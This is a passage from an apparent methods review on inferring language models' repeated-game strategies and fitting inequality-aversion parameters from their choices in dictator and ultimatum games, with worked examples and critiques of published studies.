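Suppose first that the list contains only GRIM and TFT, with equal prior probabilities and β = 0.9. The likelihood is 0.9⁹ × 0.1 = 0.0387 for GRIM and 0.9⁷ × 0.1³ = 0.00048 for TFT. GRIM is 81 times as likely, so its posterior probability is 81/82, or 0.988. Only rounds 5 and 6 affect this comparison, because the two strategies prescribe the same move in all the others. Each multiplies the odds in favour of GRIM by 0.9/0.1 = 9.

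The result depends on β and on the list of candidate strategies. At β = 0.7, the posterior for GRIM is only 0.84. If the researcher keeps β at 0.9 and adds WSLS to the list, the odds become 81 to 9 to 1, and the posterior for GRIM falls to 0.89 with the same data.

A strategy can also have a high posterior but fit the moves poorly. If GRIM matched six moves and TFT four, GRIM's posterior would again be 0.988, but a real GRIM player with β = 0.9 would match six or fewer moves in only about one game in 80.

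### Scripted partners that separate the strategies

Suppose the partner and the player both cooperate in all ten rounds. ALLC, TFT and GRIM each match every move, so each has a likelihood of β¹⁰ and a posterior of one third. The likelihood depends only on the sum of the three shares, so the split the software returns depends on its starting values. The researcher should therefore report the sum.

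The strategies can be told apart only if the partner defects. The table shows the moves that seven strategies make against three scripted partners when there are no errors. T2 defects twice after its partner defects, then returns to cooperation.

| Strategy | Partner always cooperates | Partner defects in rounds 3 and 8 | Partner always defects |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALLC | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC |
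| Tit-for-two-tats | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCCCCCCCC | CCDDDDDDDD |
| TFT | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDCCCCDC | CDDDDDDDDD |
| Forgiver | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDCCCCDC | CDCDCDCDCD |
| GRIM | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDDDDDDD | CDDDDDDDDD |
| WSLS | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDDDDDCC | CDCDCDCDCD |
| T2 | CCCCCCCCCC | CCCDDCCCDD | CDDCDDCDDC |

A model's moves against the partner that defects twice don't distinguish TFT from Forgiver, and its moves against the partner that always defects don't distinguish TFT from GRIM. Taken together, its moves against both partners distinguish all seven strategies.

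Partners that react to the model are less useful. Of the four scripted opponents that Ye and colleagues used, tit-for-tat and always cooperate never defect against a model that doesn't defect first, so only the other two provide evidence about how such a model punishes defection. Reactive partners also make models harder to compare. Tit-for-tat, for example, copies each model's previous move, so models that play differently also face different moves.

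A fixed sequence has a different weakness, because the model may notice that the partner ignores its moves. A player who wants points should then defect in every round. Short matches make this harder to notice, as does changing the rounds of the scripted defections from match to match.

### A short list applied to people facing GPT-5.2

In *Playing Against the Machine*, 234 people each played seven matches at δ = 0.8. Of these, 180 played against GPT-5.2, with no chat, chat before each match, or chat before every round. The other 54 played against another person, with chat before every round. The study used six strategies to avoid overfitting, because each person made only 30 decisions. Earlier work with the same design had estimated 24. The study also tried lists that included random play and a version of TFT that opens with defection, and kept the list with the best Bayesian information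 criterion (BIC), a score that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters.

The table below gives the estimates for the human players, in per cent. The last column gives the share of rounds that came after at least one defection in the match. Only these rounds can distinguish between ALLC, TFT, GRIM, WSLS and T2.

| Partner and chat | ALLD | ALLC | TFT | GRIM | WSLS | T2 | Error | Informative rounds |
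|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, none | 40 | 6 | 9 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 16.5 | 46.5 |
| GPT-5.2, before match | 2 | 14 | 8 | 56 | 12 | 8 | 9.0 | 15.8 |
| GPT-5.2, every round | 6 | 40 | 0 | 12 | 21 | 21 | 10.0 | 16.1 |
| Person, every round | 5 | 15 | 40 | 28 | 8 | 5 | 9.2 | 28.5 |

The study concludes that people who can chat in every round tend to reciprocate with a person and to cooperate unconditionally with the AI. The fall in TFT is statistically clear (*p* = 0.001) and the rise in ALLC less so (*p* = 0.062). But by the same estimates, 54 per cent of those facing GPT-5.2 used GRIM, WSLS or T2, all of which punish defection. The division between these strategies and ALLC depends on about five rounds per person (16 per cent of 30 decisions), and the study cautions that its shares only describe strategies consistent with the observed play. A direct count gives better evidence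 of leniency, as people with chat in every round did not punish GPT-5.2 at all after 68 per cent of its defections.

The estimates for GPT-5.2 also varied. TFT accounted for 90 per cent without chat, 47 per cent with chat before the match (alongside 43 per cent GRIM) and 64 per cent with chat in every round. The study attributes this variation to the different histories human players created, not to a change in the model. Without chat, GPT-5.2 often punished until the end of the match, which both TFT and GRIM would do if the person kept defecting.

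The implementation error of 16.5 per cent in the first row means about one decision in six departed from the assigned strategy. Some people may have changed strategy between matches, which SFEM does not allow for here, or used one that wasn't on the list.

### Scores that do not add up to one

Fontana and colleagues applied SFEM to Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, all now several generations old. At each tested value of α from 0 to 1, each model played 100 games of 100 rounds against partners that cooperated at random with probability α. Llama 3 cooperated less than 30 per cent of the time unless the partner always cooperated. Llama 2 went from almost always defecting to cooperating as α rose, with the sharpest change between 0.6 and 0.7.

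The strategy scores can't be the φₖ of the likelihood above, because they need not add up to 1. If they work like the proportion of matching moves, the example game would give GRIM 0.9, WSLS 0.8 and TFT 0.7. These add up to 2.4 because one move can match several strategies. The ranking of the strategies is still informative.

Llama 3's play was closest to GRIM at every value of α, the partner's probability of cooperating. Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were closest to GRIM against hostile partners and to ALLC once α passed about 0.6. Fontana and colleagues contrast the models' GRIM in hostile conditions with the ALLD that people usually play. GRIM cooperates only until the partner's first defection, which takes 1/(1 − α) rounds on average. At α = 0.2, GRIM and ALLD therefore differ in about 1.25 rounds out of 100 and make the same moves in the rest, so the contrast reflects only whether the player opens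 with cooperation.

A strategy specifies a move for every history, so a player who follows GRIM will not turn into an ALLC player when the partner becomes friendlier. The switch to ALLC therefore suggests that Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 were following some rule missing from the list, perhaps one that tolerates defections as long as they are rare.

### Classifiers trained on simulated players

A classifier learns to recognise strategies from examples. Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) simulated players of ALLC, ALLD, TFT and WSLS in *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, some without errors and some with a 5 per cent error rate. They trained several classifiers to identify the strategy used in each game. The best, a long short-term memory network (LSTM), is a neural network that reads a sequence in order. It was about 94 per cent accurate on the games with errors. They then applied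 it to ten-round games between language models.

Huynh and colleagues analysed only games in which the classifier gave one strategy a probability above 0.9 for each player. They set the other games aside as possible signs of new behaviour. This threshold removes ambiguous games, but it doesn't remove players whose strategy is missing from the classifier's list, because the classifier has to divide its probability among the four strategies on the list.

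GRIM, for instance, was not one of the four strategies. If a player follows GRIM perfectly against the partner that defects in rounds 3 and 8, then, given the game's history, WSLS matches nine of the player's ten moves, ALLD seven, TFT five and ALLC three. An ideal classifier assuming a 5 per cent error rate would give WSLS a probability of 0.997.

Huynh and colleagues also counted a game under every strategy that fitted it. A game of unbroken mutual cooperation fits ALLC, TFT and WSLS, so a model that played only such games would seem to use each of the three a third of the time. WSLS was the most common label for Llama 3.1 405B (46.5 per cent) and GPT-4o (34.1 per cent), but some of those labels may reflect only steady cooperation. The Llama result is also inconsistent with the paper's conclusion, which describes the model as frequently defaulting to ALLD.

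The payoff-scaling study, by many of the same researchers, replaced the 0.9 cut with a more transparent method. The study first checks each game's moves against the same four strategies. If exactly one strategy fits every move, the study records the label as deduced. If several fit, the LSTM ranks them, and the study marks the game as ambiguous. If none fits, the LSTM picks the closest, and the study marks the game as unmatched.

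Among the games labelled TFT, 94.6 per cent were unmatched, as were 97.1 per cent of those labelled WSLS. The study therefore treats these labels only as resemblances. A single unmatched game is weak evidence that a player isn't following the strategy, since a TFT player with a 5 per cent error rate plays ten rounds without a mistake only 60 per cent of the time. But for 94.6 per cent of a TFT player's games to be unmatched, the error rate would have to be about 25 per cent, or somewhat lower if the classifier labelled unbroken cooperation as ALLC. The labels become unreliable at such error rates. The LSTM's accuracy on simulated games fell from 98.5 per cent at the error rates used in training to 81.1 per cent at an error rate of 20 per cent. Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Nano departed from the nearest strategy in about two rounds out of ten.

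The prompt in this study gave the length of the game as ten rounds. A model that copied its partner for nine rounds and then defected in the tenth would often fit none of the four strategies, although its own strategy is simple and sensible.

### Complete strategies and searches for a program

Another approach is to have the model write its whole strategy. Willis, Du and Leibo (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Lead to Cooperation*, asked GPT-4o to describe strategies in plain language and then turn them into Python programs. They collected 25 programs for each combination of three attitudes (aggressive, cooperative and neutral) and three prompt styles. Programs produced with the same prompt style then played 1,000-round matches against one another, with the usual payoffs.

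A program gives a move for every history, including those that rarely occur in matches between models. The researcher can read it and test it against any number of scripted partners without querying the model again. Many of GPT-4o's programs searched for patterns in the partner's moves, which none of the named strategies do.

With the plainest prompt, neutral programs earned 2.99 points per round against cooperative ones, close to the 3 points that steady mutual cooperation earns. Willis and colleagues take the similarity between neutral and cooperative programs as a sign that GPT-4o is biased towards cooperation. But these payoffs don't show which strategy the neutral programs use, because ALLC and GRIM both earn 3 against a cooperator. Play against the scripted partners described above could distinguish ALLC from GRIM.

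When the prompt had GPT-4o criticise and rewrite its strategies before coding them, aggressive programs earned 2.57 points against cooperative ones, up from 2.09, mainly because they cooperated more. Such programs show how GPT-4o would instruct an agent, but it might choose differently when it plays round by round.

Researchers can also search for a program that reproduces moves the model has already made. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues did this for repeated rock-paper-scissors in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026). They used AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that repeatedly has a language model rewrite programs and keeps the ones that score well. The human data came from 411 people who each played 300 rounds against one of 15 scripted bots. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.1 and the open-weight GPT OSS 120B each played 20 games against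 every bot, which gave 90,000 choices per model.

The score rewarded programs that predicted games they had not been fitted to, and also favoured shorter and simpler code. For each player type, the researchers took the best predictive score, kept the programs within 0.005 of it, and chose the simplest. (Random guessing scores 1/3 on this scale and perfect prediction scores 1.) All five chosen programs learn which moves have paid well and keep a record of the opponent's habits. They differ in how detailed the record is:

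| Players | What the program records about the opponent |
|---|---|
| People, GPT OSS 120B | How often it plays each move |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash | How often each move follows each previous move |
| GPT-5.1 | A three-way table (27 entries) instead of a two-way one (9 entries) |

This fits the results of play, in which the two Gemini models and GPT-5.1 won more often than people did. The researchers also fitted each program to the other players' data. The program for any one of these three models predicted the other two models' choices almost as well as its own model's. Predictions were less accurate when the human program was applied to the models or a model's program was applied to people.

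The researchers present the programs as hypotheses about behaviour, which need not match what happens inside a model. The human program describes an average over 411 people, some of whom may have tracked the opponent much more closely than others. Because a language model proposes the programs, the search is probably biased towards ideas that are common in the literature. Still, a search like this could find a rule such as "cooperate while the partner defects less than a third of the time", which SFEM can find only if someone has included it among the candidate strategies.

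### Choosing the list and testing for a missing strategy

A reasonable list for SFEM starts with the strategies common among people (ALLD, TFT and GRIM) and adds ALLC and WSLS. The researcher can find others to add by counting the model's moves after each possible outcome of the previous round. If a model cooperates about half the time after defecting against a cooperator, the list needs a strategy that cooperates with an intermediate probability in that situation. Before fitting, the researcher should check how many rounds of the planned matches would have each pair of strategies making different moves, and merge any pair that would never differ.

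BIC can then help the researcher decide whether to include an extra strategy. Each one adds a parameter, so it has to raise the log-likelihood by more than half the logarithm of the sample size, or 2.3 for 100 games. The sample size should be the number of games, not moves, or the number of prompt variants if replies within a variant are very similar. BIC only ranks the lists of strategies that the researcher has tried, and all of them may be wrong.

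A missing strategy can be hard to notice because the fit may look good. Suppose a model always plays tit-for-two-tats, without errors, and the list contains only ALLC, ALLD and TFT. Half the games are against the partner that defects in rounds 3 and 8, and half are against the one that always defects. ALLC matches all ten moves against the first partner, and TFT matches nine of the ten against the second. SFEM will estimate about 50 per cent ALLC, 50 per cent TFT and β = 0.95, which looks like a mixture of two familiar strategies with few errors.

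The same data contain several signs of the mistake. The strategy shares depend entirely on the partner, much as in Fontana and colleagues' results. Every supposed error falls in round 2 against the partner that always defects, whereas random errors would be spread over all rounds. In games simulated from the fitted mixture, half the players cooperate throughout against that partner, which the model never did.

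The researcher should therefore fit the strategies separately for each partner, tabulate the errors by round and by previous outcome, and compare simulated games with the real ones. The researcher can also test how well the fitted list predicts new games compared with a much more flexible model. Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues compared their programs with a recurrent neural network, and the programs predicted at least as well. If the network had predicted much better, the programs would have been missing some regularity in the play.

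### Checking recovery on simulated players

Researchers should test each of these procedures on simulated players whose strategies they know before applying it to a language model. The simulation must use the same partners, number of rounds and number of games as the experiment. The payoff-scaling study trained its classifier on players who faced random opponents, and defections are frequent in such games. The language models, however, played against copies of themselves. When two copies cooperate throughout, no classifier can distinguish ALLC from TFT, however accurate it was in training.

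In simple cases, the researcher can calculate the error rate directly. Suppose a TFT player makes random errors in 10 per cent of moves, and the researcher has to decide between TFT and GRIM after one ten-round game:

| Partner | Rounds that separate TFT from GRIM | Chance of choosing GRIM by mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in rounds 3 and 8 | 5 | 0.9% |
| Defects in round 8 only | 1 | 10% |
| Never defects | 0 | 50% (a guess) |

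These figures assume that GRIM defects forever once the partner has defected. The memory-one version of GRIM returns to cooperation if both players cooperate after an error, so its moves differ from TFT's in fewer rounds. Researchers should state which version they used.

For a full test, the researcher simulates several hundred data sets from a known mixture, such as 60 per cent TFT and 40 per cent GRIM with β = 0.9, and runs the estimator on each. The average estimates should be close to the true values, and their spread shows how precise the real study's estimates can be. The simulations should also include some players who don't fit the method's assumptions, such as one who randomises in every round and one whose strategy is not on the list. If the estimator gives the off-list player a confident label, as the four-strategy classifier would for a GRIM player, the list needs more strategies.

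## Fitting social-preference parameters

A strategy specifies what a player does after each history of a game, but players with different motives can follow the same strategy. To study motives, researchers usually have the player choose between pairs of payoffs, where each pair has one payoff for the player and one for someone else, and fit a utility function to the choices.

### Two utility functions

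The most widely used function comes from a 1999 paper by the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt. If the player receives *x* and the other person receives *y*, it is

*U* = *x* − α max(*y* − *x*, 0) − β max(*x* − *y*, 0)

α measures how much the player dislikes receiving less than the other person, and β how much she dislikes receiving more. (This β is unrelated to the one in the SFEM likelihood.) With α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, receiving 4 while the other person receives 10 is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, and the reverse is worth 10 − 0.25 × 6 = 8.5. Economists often call α envy and β guilt, though a model can have a high β without feeling anything.

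*Meta-Analysis of Distributional Preferences Estimates* (Nunnari and Pozzi, 2022) combined 289 estimates for human subjects from 40 articles. The average α was 0.467 and the average β was 0.331, with large differences between studies. Estimates of α were higher and estimates of β were lower when subjects played a strategic game than when they made decisions alone.

Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin's 2002 function instead puts a weight *w* on the other person's payoff:

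*U* = (1 − *w*)*x* + *wy*, where *w* = ρ*r* + σ*s* + θ*q*

The indicator *r* is 1 when the player is ahead, *s* is 1 when she is behind, and *q* is −1 if the other person has behaved badly. Each is otherwise 0. Without the last term, this is the Fehr–Schmidt function in another notation, with ρ = β and σ = −α. Fehr and Schmidt assumed that neither α nor β is negative, which rules out a player who helps people richer than herself. In the Charness–Rabin form, such a player has a positive σ. With σ = 0.3, she would give up a split of 5 each to receive 4 while the other person receives 9.

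The reciprocity term θ*q* lets a player's choice between the same payoffs depend on how the other person has behaved. Suppose ρ = 0.3 and θ = 0.4, and the player can take 10 and leave the other person 2, or take 9 and leave 8. Normally she takes 9, because its utility is 8.7 against 7.6. If the other person has just cheated her, *w* falls to −0.1 and she takes 10. A Fehr–Schmidt player with β = 0.3 takes 9 in both cases, so a researcher who fits that function to data from both situations will get a β between the values that fit each one separately, and the choices will look quite noisy.

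### A worked estimate of β

Suppose a model chooses between (10, 0), where it gets 10 and the other player gets nothing, and an equal split of *y* each. The value of *y* is 9, 7, 5 or 3, depending on the question. The utility of (10, 0) is 10 − 10β, and the utility of the equal split is *y*. Under the logit rule, the log-odds of choosing the equal split are therefore λ(*y* − 10 + 10β).

| Equal split | Share choosing it | Log-odds | Utility gap at β = 0.5 | Predicted share at λ = 1.1 |
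|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 each | 0.99 | 4.60 | 4 | 0.988 |
| 7 each | 0.90 | 2.20 | 2 | 0.900 |
| 5 each | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 3 each | 0.10 | −2.20 | −2 | 0.100 |

The model is indifferent at 5 each, so 5 = 10 − 10β and β is 0.5. A utility gap of 2 produces log-odds of 2.20, so λ is about 1.1 at the temperature the researcher used. Fitting all four rows together by maximum likelihood gives nearly the same estimates (β = 0.50 and λ = 1.11).

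With 100 independent replies to each question, the standard errors are about 0.014 for β and 0.10 for λ. More than half the information about β comes from the 5-each question, where the model is indifferent.

### When the choices give only a bound

Researchers usually estimate α by having the model respond to offers in an ultimatum game. Suppose it accepts 1 out of 10, leaving the proposer with 9. Refusing would give both players nothing, so if the model chooses without error, its utility from accepting, 1 − 8α, must be at least zero. α is therefore at most 0.125, but it could be 0.1, zero or negative.

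Accepting smaller offers lowers the upper bound on α but never gives a lower bound. If the model accepts one cent out of ten dollars, α is at most about 0.001. A model that accepts every offer has no point estimate of α, so the researcher should report the upper bound. If a model refuses $2 out of $10 but accepts $3, α lies between 0.33 and 0.75. If it also refuses an equal split, no value of α explains its choices, because neither player is behind in an equal split.

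The same problem arises with other parameters. Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues (2026), in *Sparks of Rationality*, found that a Qwen3 model prompted to feel fear rejected every gamble they offered, which left its loss aversion unidentifiable. In their graph, they drew a line labelled as a proxy just beyond the most attractive gamble the model had refused.

Dictator games with a fixed sum also reveal little about β, because they show only whether it is above or below 0.5. Each unit the dictator gives away lowers her payoff by 1 and reduces the gap between the players by 2, so a Fehr–Schmidt player keeps everything if β is below 0.5 and gives exactly half if it is above. Repeating the game a thousand times with the same result does not narrow the estimate further. The average human β of 0.331 is below 0.5, so a model that gives nothing does not necessarily care less about others than the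 average person does.

The function also cannot explain a dictator who consistently gives away 30 or 60 per cent, except as error. Nunnari and Pozzi describe a variant that includes squared terms for the size of the gap, which allows such choices but adds two more parameters.

### Choosing the menus

The remedy is to choose payoffs whose thresholds cover the range of plausible values. In each pair below, the model's own payoff comes first.

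| First option | Second option | A Fehr–Schmidt player takes the second if |
|---|---|---|
| (10, 0) | (7, 7) | β is above 0.3 |
| (10, 0) | (5, 5) | β is above 0.5 |
| (5, 9) | (4, 4) | α is above 0.25 |
| (5, 5) | (4, 9) | α is below −0.2 |

The last question gives the lower bound on α that the ultimatum game can't. A model that accepts 1 out of 10 and also prefers (5, 5) to (4, 9) has an α between −0.2 and 0.125. In these questions no opponent has made an insulting offer, so they measure dislike of being behind separately from the wish to punish. A refusal in the ultimatum game may reflect both.

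Questions about α tend to be less informative than questions about β because their payoff gaps are smaller. The second question in the table has a gap of 10, and the third has a gap of 4. Near indifference, information rises with the square of the gap, so a reply to the second question provides 6.25 times as much information about β as a reply to the third provides about α. To estimate α as precisely as β, the researcher needs correspondingly more replies or larger payoffs.

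Changing the exchange rate between the players also helps distinguish motives for giving. Suppose the model has 12 tokens, each worth 1 point to itself if kept or 2 points to the other player if given away. Giving away 4 leaves each player with 8 points, and a Fehr–Schmidt player does so if β is above 1/3. Giving away 6 divides the tokens equally but leaves the other player with twice as many points. Giving away all 12 maximises the total. In an ordinary dictator game, giving half is both the equal outcome and the most obvious choice. Dodivers and Rafai (2025), in *Uncovering the fairness of AI*, examine whether ChatGPT's habit of giving away half reflects a focal point, inequality aversion or altruism.

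Before fitting a utility function, the researcher should check that the choices don't contradict one another, because no utility function can explain choices that do. Seror (2025), in *The Moral Mind(s) of Large Language Models*, gave each of 39 models 161 rounds of constrained choices about five moral questions and compared their consistency with that of random choices from the same options. Only seven models passed this test at the 5 per cent level, and about two would have passed by chance. Choices about money seem to be more consistent, as in Wang, Yao and colleagues' budget task, but a researcher can't assume this.

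### Pooling prompt variants

Fitting one pair of parameters to replies from all the prompt variants can give estimates that don't match the model's behavior under any of them. Suppose a researcher asks the four questions from the worked example in 12 variants. The model behaves as if β were 0.3 in six of them and 0.7 in the other six, and λ is 3 in all 12, so its choices are quite sharp. A pooled fit gives a β of about 0.51 and a λ of about 0.7. The researcher would wrongly conclude that the model is moderately concerned about inequality and rather noisy.

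With 40 replies per question in each variant, the usual formula gives this pooled β a standard error below 0.01. Estimating β separately for each of the 12 variants and using the spread of the estimates gives a standard error of about 0.06. The researcher can also resample whole variants and refit both parameters each time. If β varies this much, the 12 separate estimates are more useful than their average.

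Fitting software often searches for a parameter's value only between limits set by the researcher. If a model never takes the equal split, the estimate will be at the lower limit. An average of such estimates over variants or personas depends partly on the limits, so researchers should report the share of estimates at a limit next to the average.

### Why an ultimatum offer does not measure kindness

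An offer in the ultimatum game depends on what the proposer values and on which offers she expects the other player to refuse, so a larger offer doesn't necessarily show more concern for others. Suppose a perfectly selfish proposer with 10 to divide believes that the other player will certainly accept 4 but will refuse 3 half the time. Offering 4 earns her 6, and offering 3 earns her 3.5 on average, so she offers 4. Another proposer has some concern for the other player, with a β of 0.4, but believes that the other player will accept anything. She values an equal split at 5 and keeping everything at 6, so she offers nothing.

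The researcher can ask the proposer how likely the other player is to accept each offer, or use a dictator game so that these beliefs shouldn't affect the offer. They may still affect it if the model draws on its knowledge of the ultimatum game. In *What Do LLMs Want?*, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) used a dictator game in which the proposer keeps the whole pot if the other player refuses, so the proposer can't lose money from a refusal. Microsoft's Phi 4 nevertheless justified an offer of 40 per cent on the grounds that people commonly accept offers of 40 to 50 per cent. Its offer may reflect its knowledge of the ultimatum game more than concern for the other player.

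### Early estimates from ultimatum offers

Ross, Kim and Lo (2024), in *LLM economicus?*, made one of the first attempts to estimate these parameters for several language models. Six of the nine models they tested, including GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Gemini 1.0 Pro, calculated payoffs reliably enough to be included. They sampled each model 100 times per setting at temperature 1. They give the number of settings as 56 alongside the estimates, but as 10 in an appendix describing the ultimatum data. They report that the models generally had a higher β and a lower α than people.

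The result for β depends on a formula that doesn't suit the data. Ross and colleagues set β equal to 1 minus the average share offered, citing a 2011 study of people by Blanco, Engelmann and Normann. The formula works for questions like those in the worked example if the share is the equal split that leaves the player indifferent, so 1 − 5/10 gives a β of 0.5. Applied to offers, it gives more generous players a lower β. GPT-4 offered 46 per cent and gets 0.54, while LLaMA 2 13B offered 56 per cent and gets 0.44. A proposer who offered nothing would get 1. A person who offered 40 per cent, which is typical in experiments, would get 0.60 and appear more averse to being ahead than any of the six models.

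The finding for α is better supported, because it comes from the offers the models accepted as responders. Most models accepted lower offers than people tend to. LLaMA 2 13B refused every offer, and its α was too large to fit on the graph.

Corazzini, Deriu and Guerzoni (2025), in *Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*, used a similar method with Google's Gemma-7B, repeating each pot size from 2 to 10 dollars 100 times. They estimated β at about 0.542 and α at about 0.454, and concluded that Gemma minds being ahead more than being behind, the reverse of what is usually assumed about people. The β estimate comes from Gemma's average offer, matches what Ross and colleagues' formula would give for an offer of about 46 per cent, and has the same defect.

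Gemma's α of 0.454 is also doubtful. Corazzini and colleagues describe Gemma as accepting any positive offer, which puts α at or below 0.125 if the offers include 1 dollar out of 10. At 0.454, accepting that dollar would give a utility of −2.6, so Gemma should have refused it. The higher estimate could come from averaging over pots of different sizes. If a responder starts accepting at *s* out of *P*, the standard formula is α = *s*/(*P* − 2*s*). For a responder who accepts any whole dollar, this gives 1 for a 3-dollar pot, 0.125 for a 10-dollar pot, and an average of 0.34 over pots of 3 to 10 dollars. These values all come from the same behaviour, and each is an upper bound on α.

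Even if 0.454 were correct, whether it is low would depend on which human estimates it is compared with. Corazzini and colleagues compare it with values of 0.6 to 1.0, based on Fehr and Schmidt's original paper, but Nunnari and Pozzi's average for people is 0.467.

### GPT-4's motives in Leng and Yuan's dictator games

*Do LLM Agents Exhibit Social Behavior?* (Leng and Yuan, 2023) studied reciprocity in GPT-4. It found that GPT-4 was more concerned with fairness than people are and less inclined to reward kindness, but strongly inclined to retaliate. In Charness–Rabin terms, GPT-4's weight on the other player fell sharply after bad behaviour and rose only a little after good behaviour. A single θ for both would hide this difference, and some later versions of the function have separate terms for kindness and unkindness.

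According to a later version of the study, the model chooses between two pairs of payoffs, where each payoff is 0, 200, 400 or 600 points. The researchers regress the choice on four motives: earning more for oneself, getting further ahead of the other player, reducing the difference between the payoffs, and increasing the total. They measure reciprocity as how often the model makes the more generous choice after the other player has helped, minus how often it does so after the other player has behaved badly.

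The regression coefficients can't be converted into Charness–Rabin parameters, because each motive enters the regression only as +1, 0 or −1. Giving up 200 points therefore counts the same as giving up 600. The coefficients show which considerations predict the choice, whereas ρ and σ measure how much of its own payoff the model will give up for each point the other player gains. To estimate ρ and σ, the researcher would have to refit the same choices using the sizes of the payoffs.

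### Cook and colleagues' estimates for nine open models

Cook and colleagues studied models with public weights and collected about 120 dictator offers from each. Most models offered close to half. Google's Gemma 3 always offered zero, and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick mostly offered little. They then fitted a Fehr–Schmidt function with logit errors and concluded that every model with an estimate, except Maverick, was notably more averse to inequality than people. Gemma 3 had no estimate.

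They use α for being ahead and β for being behind, the reverse of the usual notation, and report logarithms. The table converts their estimates into the notation used here. Its last column, derived from their equations, shows every β that fits the same offers equally well, provided α isn't negative.

| Model | Reported β (ahead) | Reported α (behind) | Values of β that fit equally well |
|---|---|---|---|
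| Llama 4 Scout | 2.59 | 2.29 | 0.87 or more |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.17 | 3.30 | 0.46 or less |
| Mistral v0.3 | 1.81 | 1.66 | 0.80 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1.53 | 2.09 | 0.70 or more |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 2.32 | 1.75 | 0.90 or more |
| OLMo 2 | 3.68 | 1.10 | 1.49 or more |
| Phi 4 | 1.48 | 1.82 | 0.71 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning | 1.63 | 1.72 | 0.75 or more |
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | 2.02 | 1.86 | 0.82 or more |

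The range is so wide because the experiment has three unknowns but its data determine only two numbers. When a dictator divides a fixed pot, the probability of each offer below half depends on λ(2β − 1), which says how quickly offers become rarer as they fall below an equal split. The probability of each offer above half depends on λ(1 + 2α). Consider three players:

- β = 0.75, α = 0 and λ = 12
- β = 1, α = 0.5 and λ = 6
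- β = 1.5, α = 1.5 and λ = 3

The two products are 6 and 12 for all three, so any given offer is exactly as likely from one as from another. More offers from the same game can't distinguish them. The small standard errors that Cook and colleagues report for most of the models don't reveal this problem, probably because the fitting software stops at about the same parameter values each time.

The reported values also imply, strangely, that eight of the nine models would destroy their own money to reduce their lead over another player. Their reported β is above 1, which Fehr and Schmidt ruled out for this reason. At β = 1.5, for example, receiving 10 while the other player gets nothing is worth −5, so a player would prefer that neither of them got anything. Dividing a pot can't test whether the models would make that choice, but a single question offering (10, 0) or (0, 0) could.

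The data still support part of the conclusion about β, because eight models have a β above 0.5, and so above the human average of 0.331, whatever the value of λ. They don't support the conclusion about α, since an α of zero fits as well as the reported values. The questions in the menu table above would identify both parameters, because their equal splits have different totals.

Cook and colleagues also found that the model's role could matter more than the choice of model. Llama 4 Scout recommended giving about 1 per cent of the pot when advising the player dividing it, but gave about 45 per cent when playing that role itself. Mistral Small 3.1 went from about 1 per cent as an adviser to 16 or 44 per cent as the player, depending on whether the prompt described the game in the first or the third person. Fitting a single β per model averages over these differences. The nearly selfish recommendations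 the models made as advisers may be more relevant to predicting how an AI agent will act on a client's behalf.

### Estimates from late 2026

Unlike earlier fits, *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (November 2026) found that a model put less weight on its partner than people did. It studied pairs making decisions under risk and estimated an average weight on the partner of 0.34 for 764 people and 0.21 for 800 simulated players, all of them Llama 3.3 70B with different persona prompts. The simulated players were also twice as likely as people to have a weight of zero or less.

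The 800 players are not independent, because they are all the same model and share a few personas. If they were independent, the gap of 0.13 between the model and people would be more than five standard errors. The average weight ranged from 0.00 to 0.39 depending on which two personas were paired, and this range is three times the gap. Many players in pairs of two risk-taking personas must also have been at or near a limit of the search, because another fitted parameter averaged 1.40 for them and the highest permitted value was 1.5.

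All the numerical estimates in this section, even the newest, are for language models released in 2025 or earlier. Estimating parameters for the newest models would require new experiments.

### Agreement between the studies, and where it could come from

Across these studies, most models give away about half, or say they would, when a prompt presents the choice as dividing money with someone. This holds for the six models in Ross and colleagues' study, for Gemma-7B, and for most of Cook and colleagues' models, and it fits the strong concern for fairness that Leng and Yuan found in GPT-4. But in *Large Language Models and the Ultimatum Game* (Araujo and Uhlig, 2026), some models came close to the selfish benchmark, others played much as people do, and others offered more than half. Models also gave up more when the responder was human than when it was an AI.

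Studies disagree about how language models respond to receiving less than the other player. The models Ross and colleagues tested accepted low offers, while GPT-4 retaliated in Leng and Yuan's games. Cook and colleagues' data are inconclusive on this question.

Models' shared tendency to split equally could well come from text about fairness. The Becker Friedman Institute's *How Does AI Distribute the Pie?* (2026), a summary of Araujo and Uhlig's study, suggests this as a reason some models play as people do, and Seror offers a similar explanation for the moral views that models have in common. Ross and colleagues can't rule out that models memorised the experiments. If the tendency does come from shared text, ten models that split equally are not ten independent pieces of evidence. Developers' later training, which rewards answers that people approve of, could produce the same agreement.

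The offers in Cook and colleagues' study support the idea of recall. They clustered near zero and near half, and any textbook discussion of these games gives the first as what a selfish player should offer and the second as what people often offer. Models defended both kinds of offer by appealing to the literature. Gemma 3 described its zero offer as rational self-interest, and Phi 4 justified its larger offers by citing research on how people react. Since a model can learn either answer from the same textbook, a selfish offer is no better evidence of a model's own preferences than a fair one.

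Cook and colleagues also found that models kept more for themselves when the prompt disguised the task as a currency exchange. A memorised norm would explain this, because the new wording doesn't trigger it. But so would real concern for the other player, if the wording made that player harder to notice. The 12-token game is a better test, because the other player is still easy to notice and an even split of the tokens no longer equalises the payoffs. A model that gives away 6 tokens is probably following the rule "split it in half", while one that gives away 4 has at least worked out what each player will receive.

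## Using persona prompts to create varied subjects

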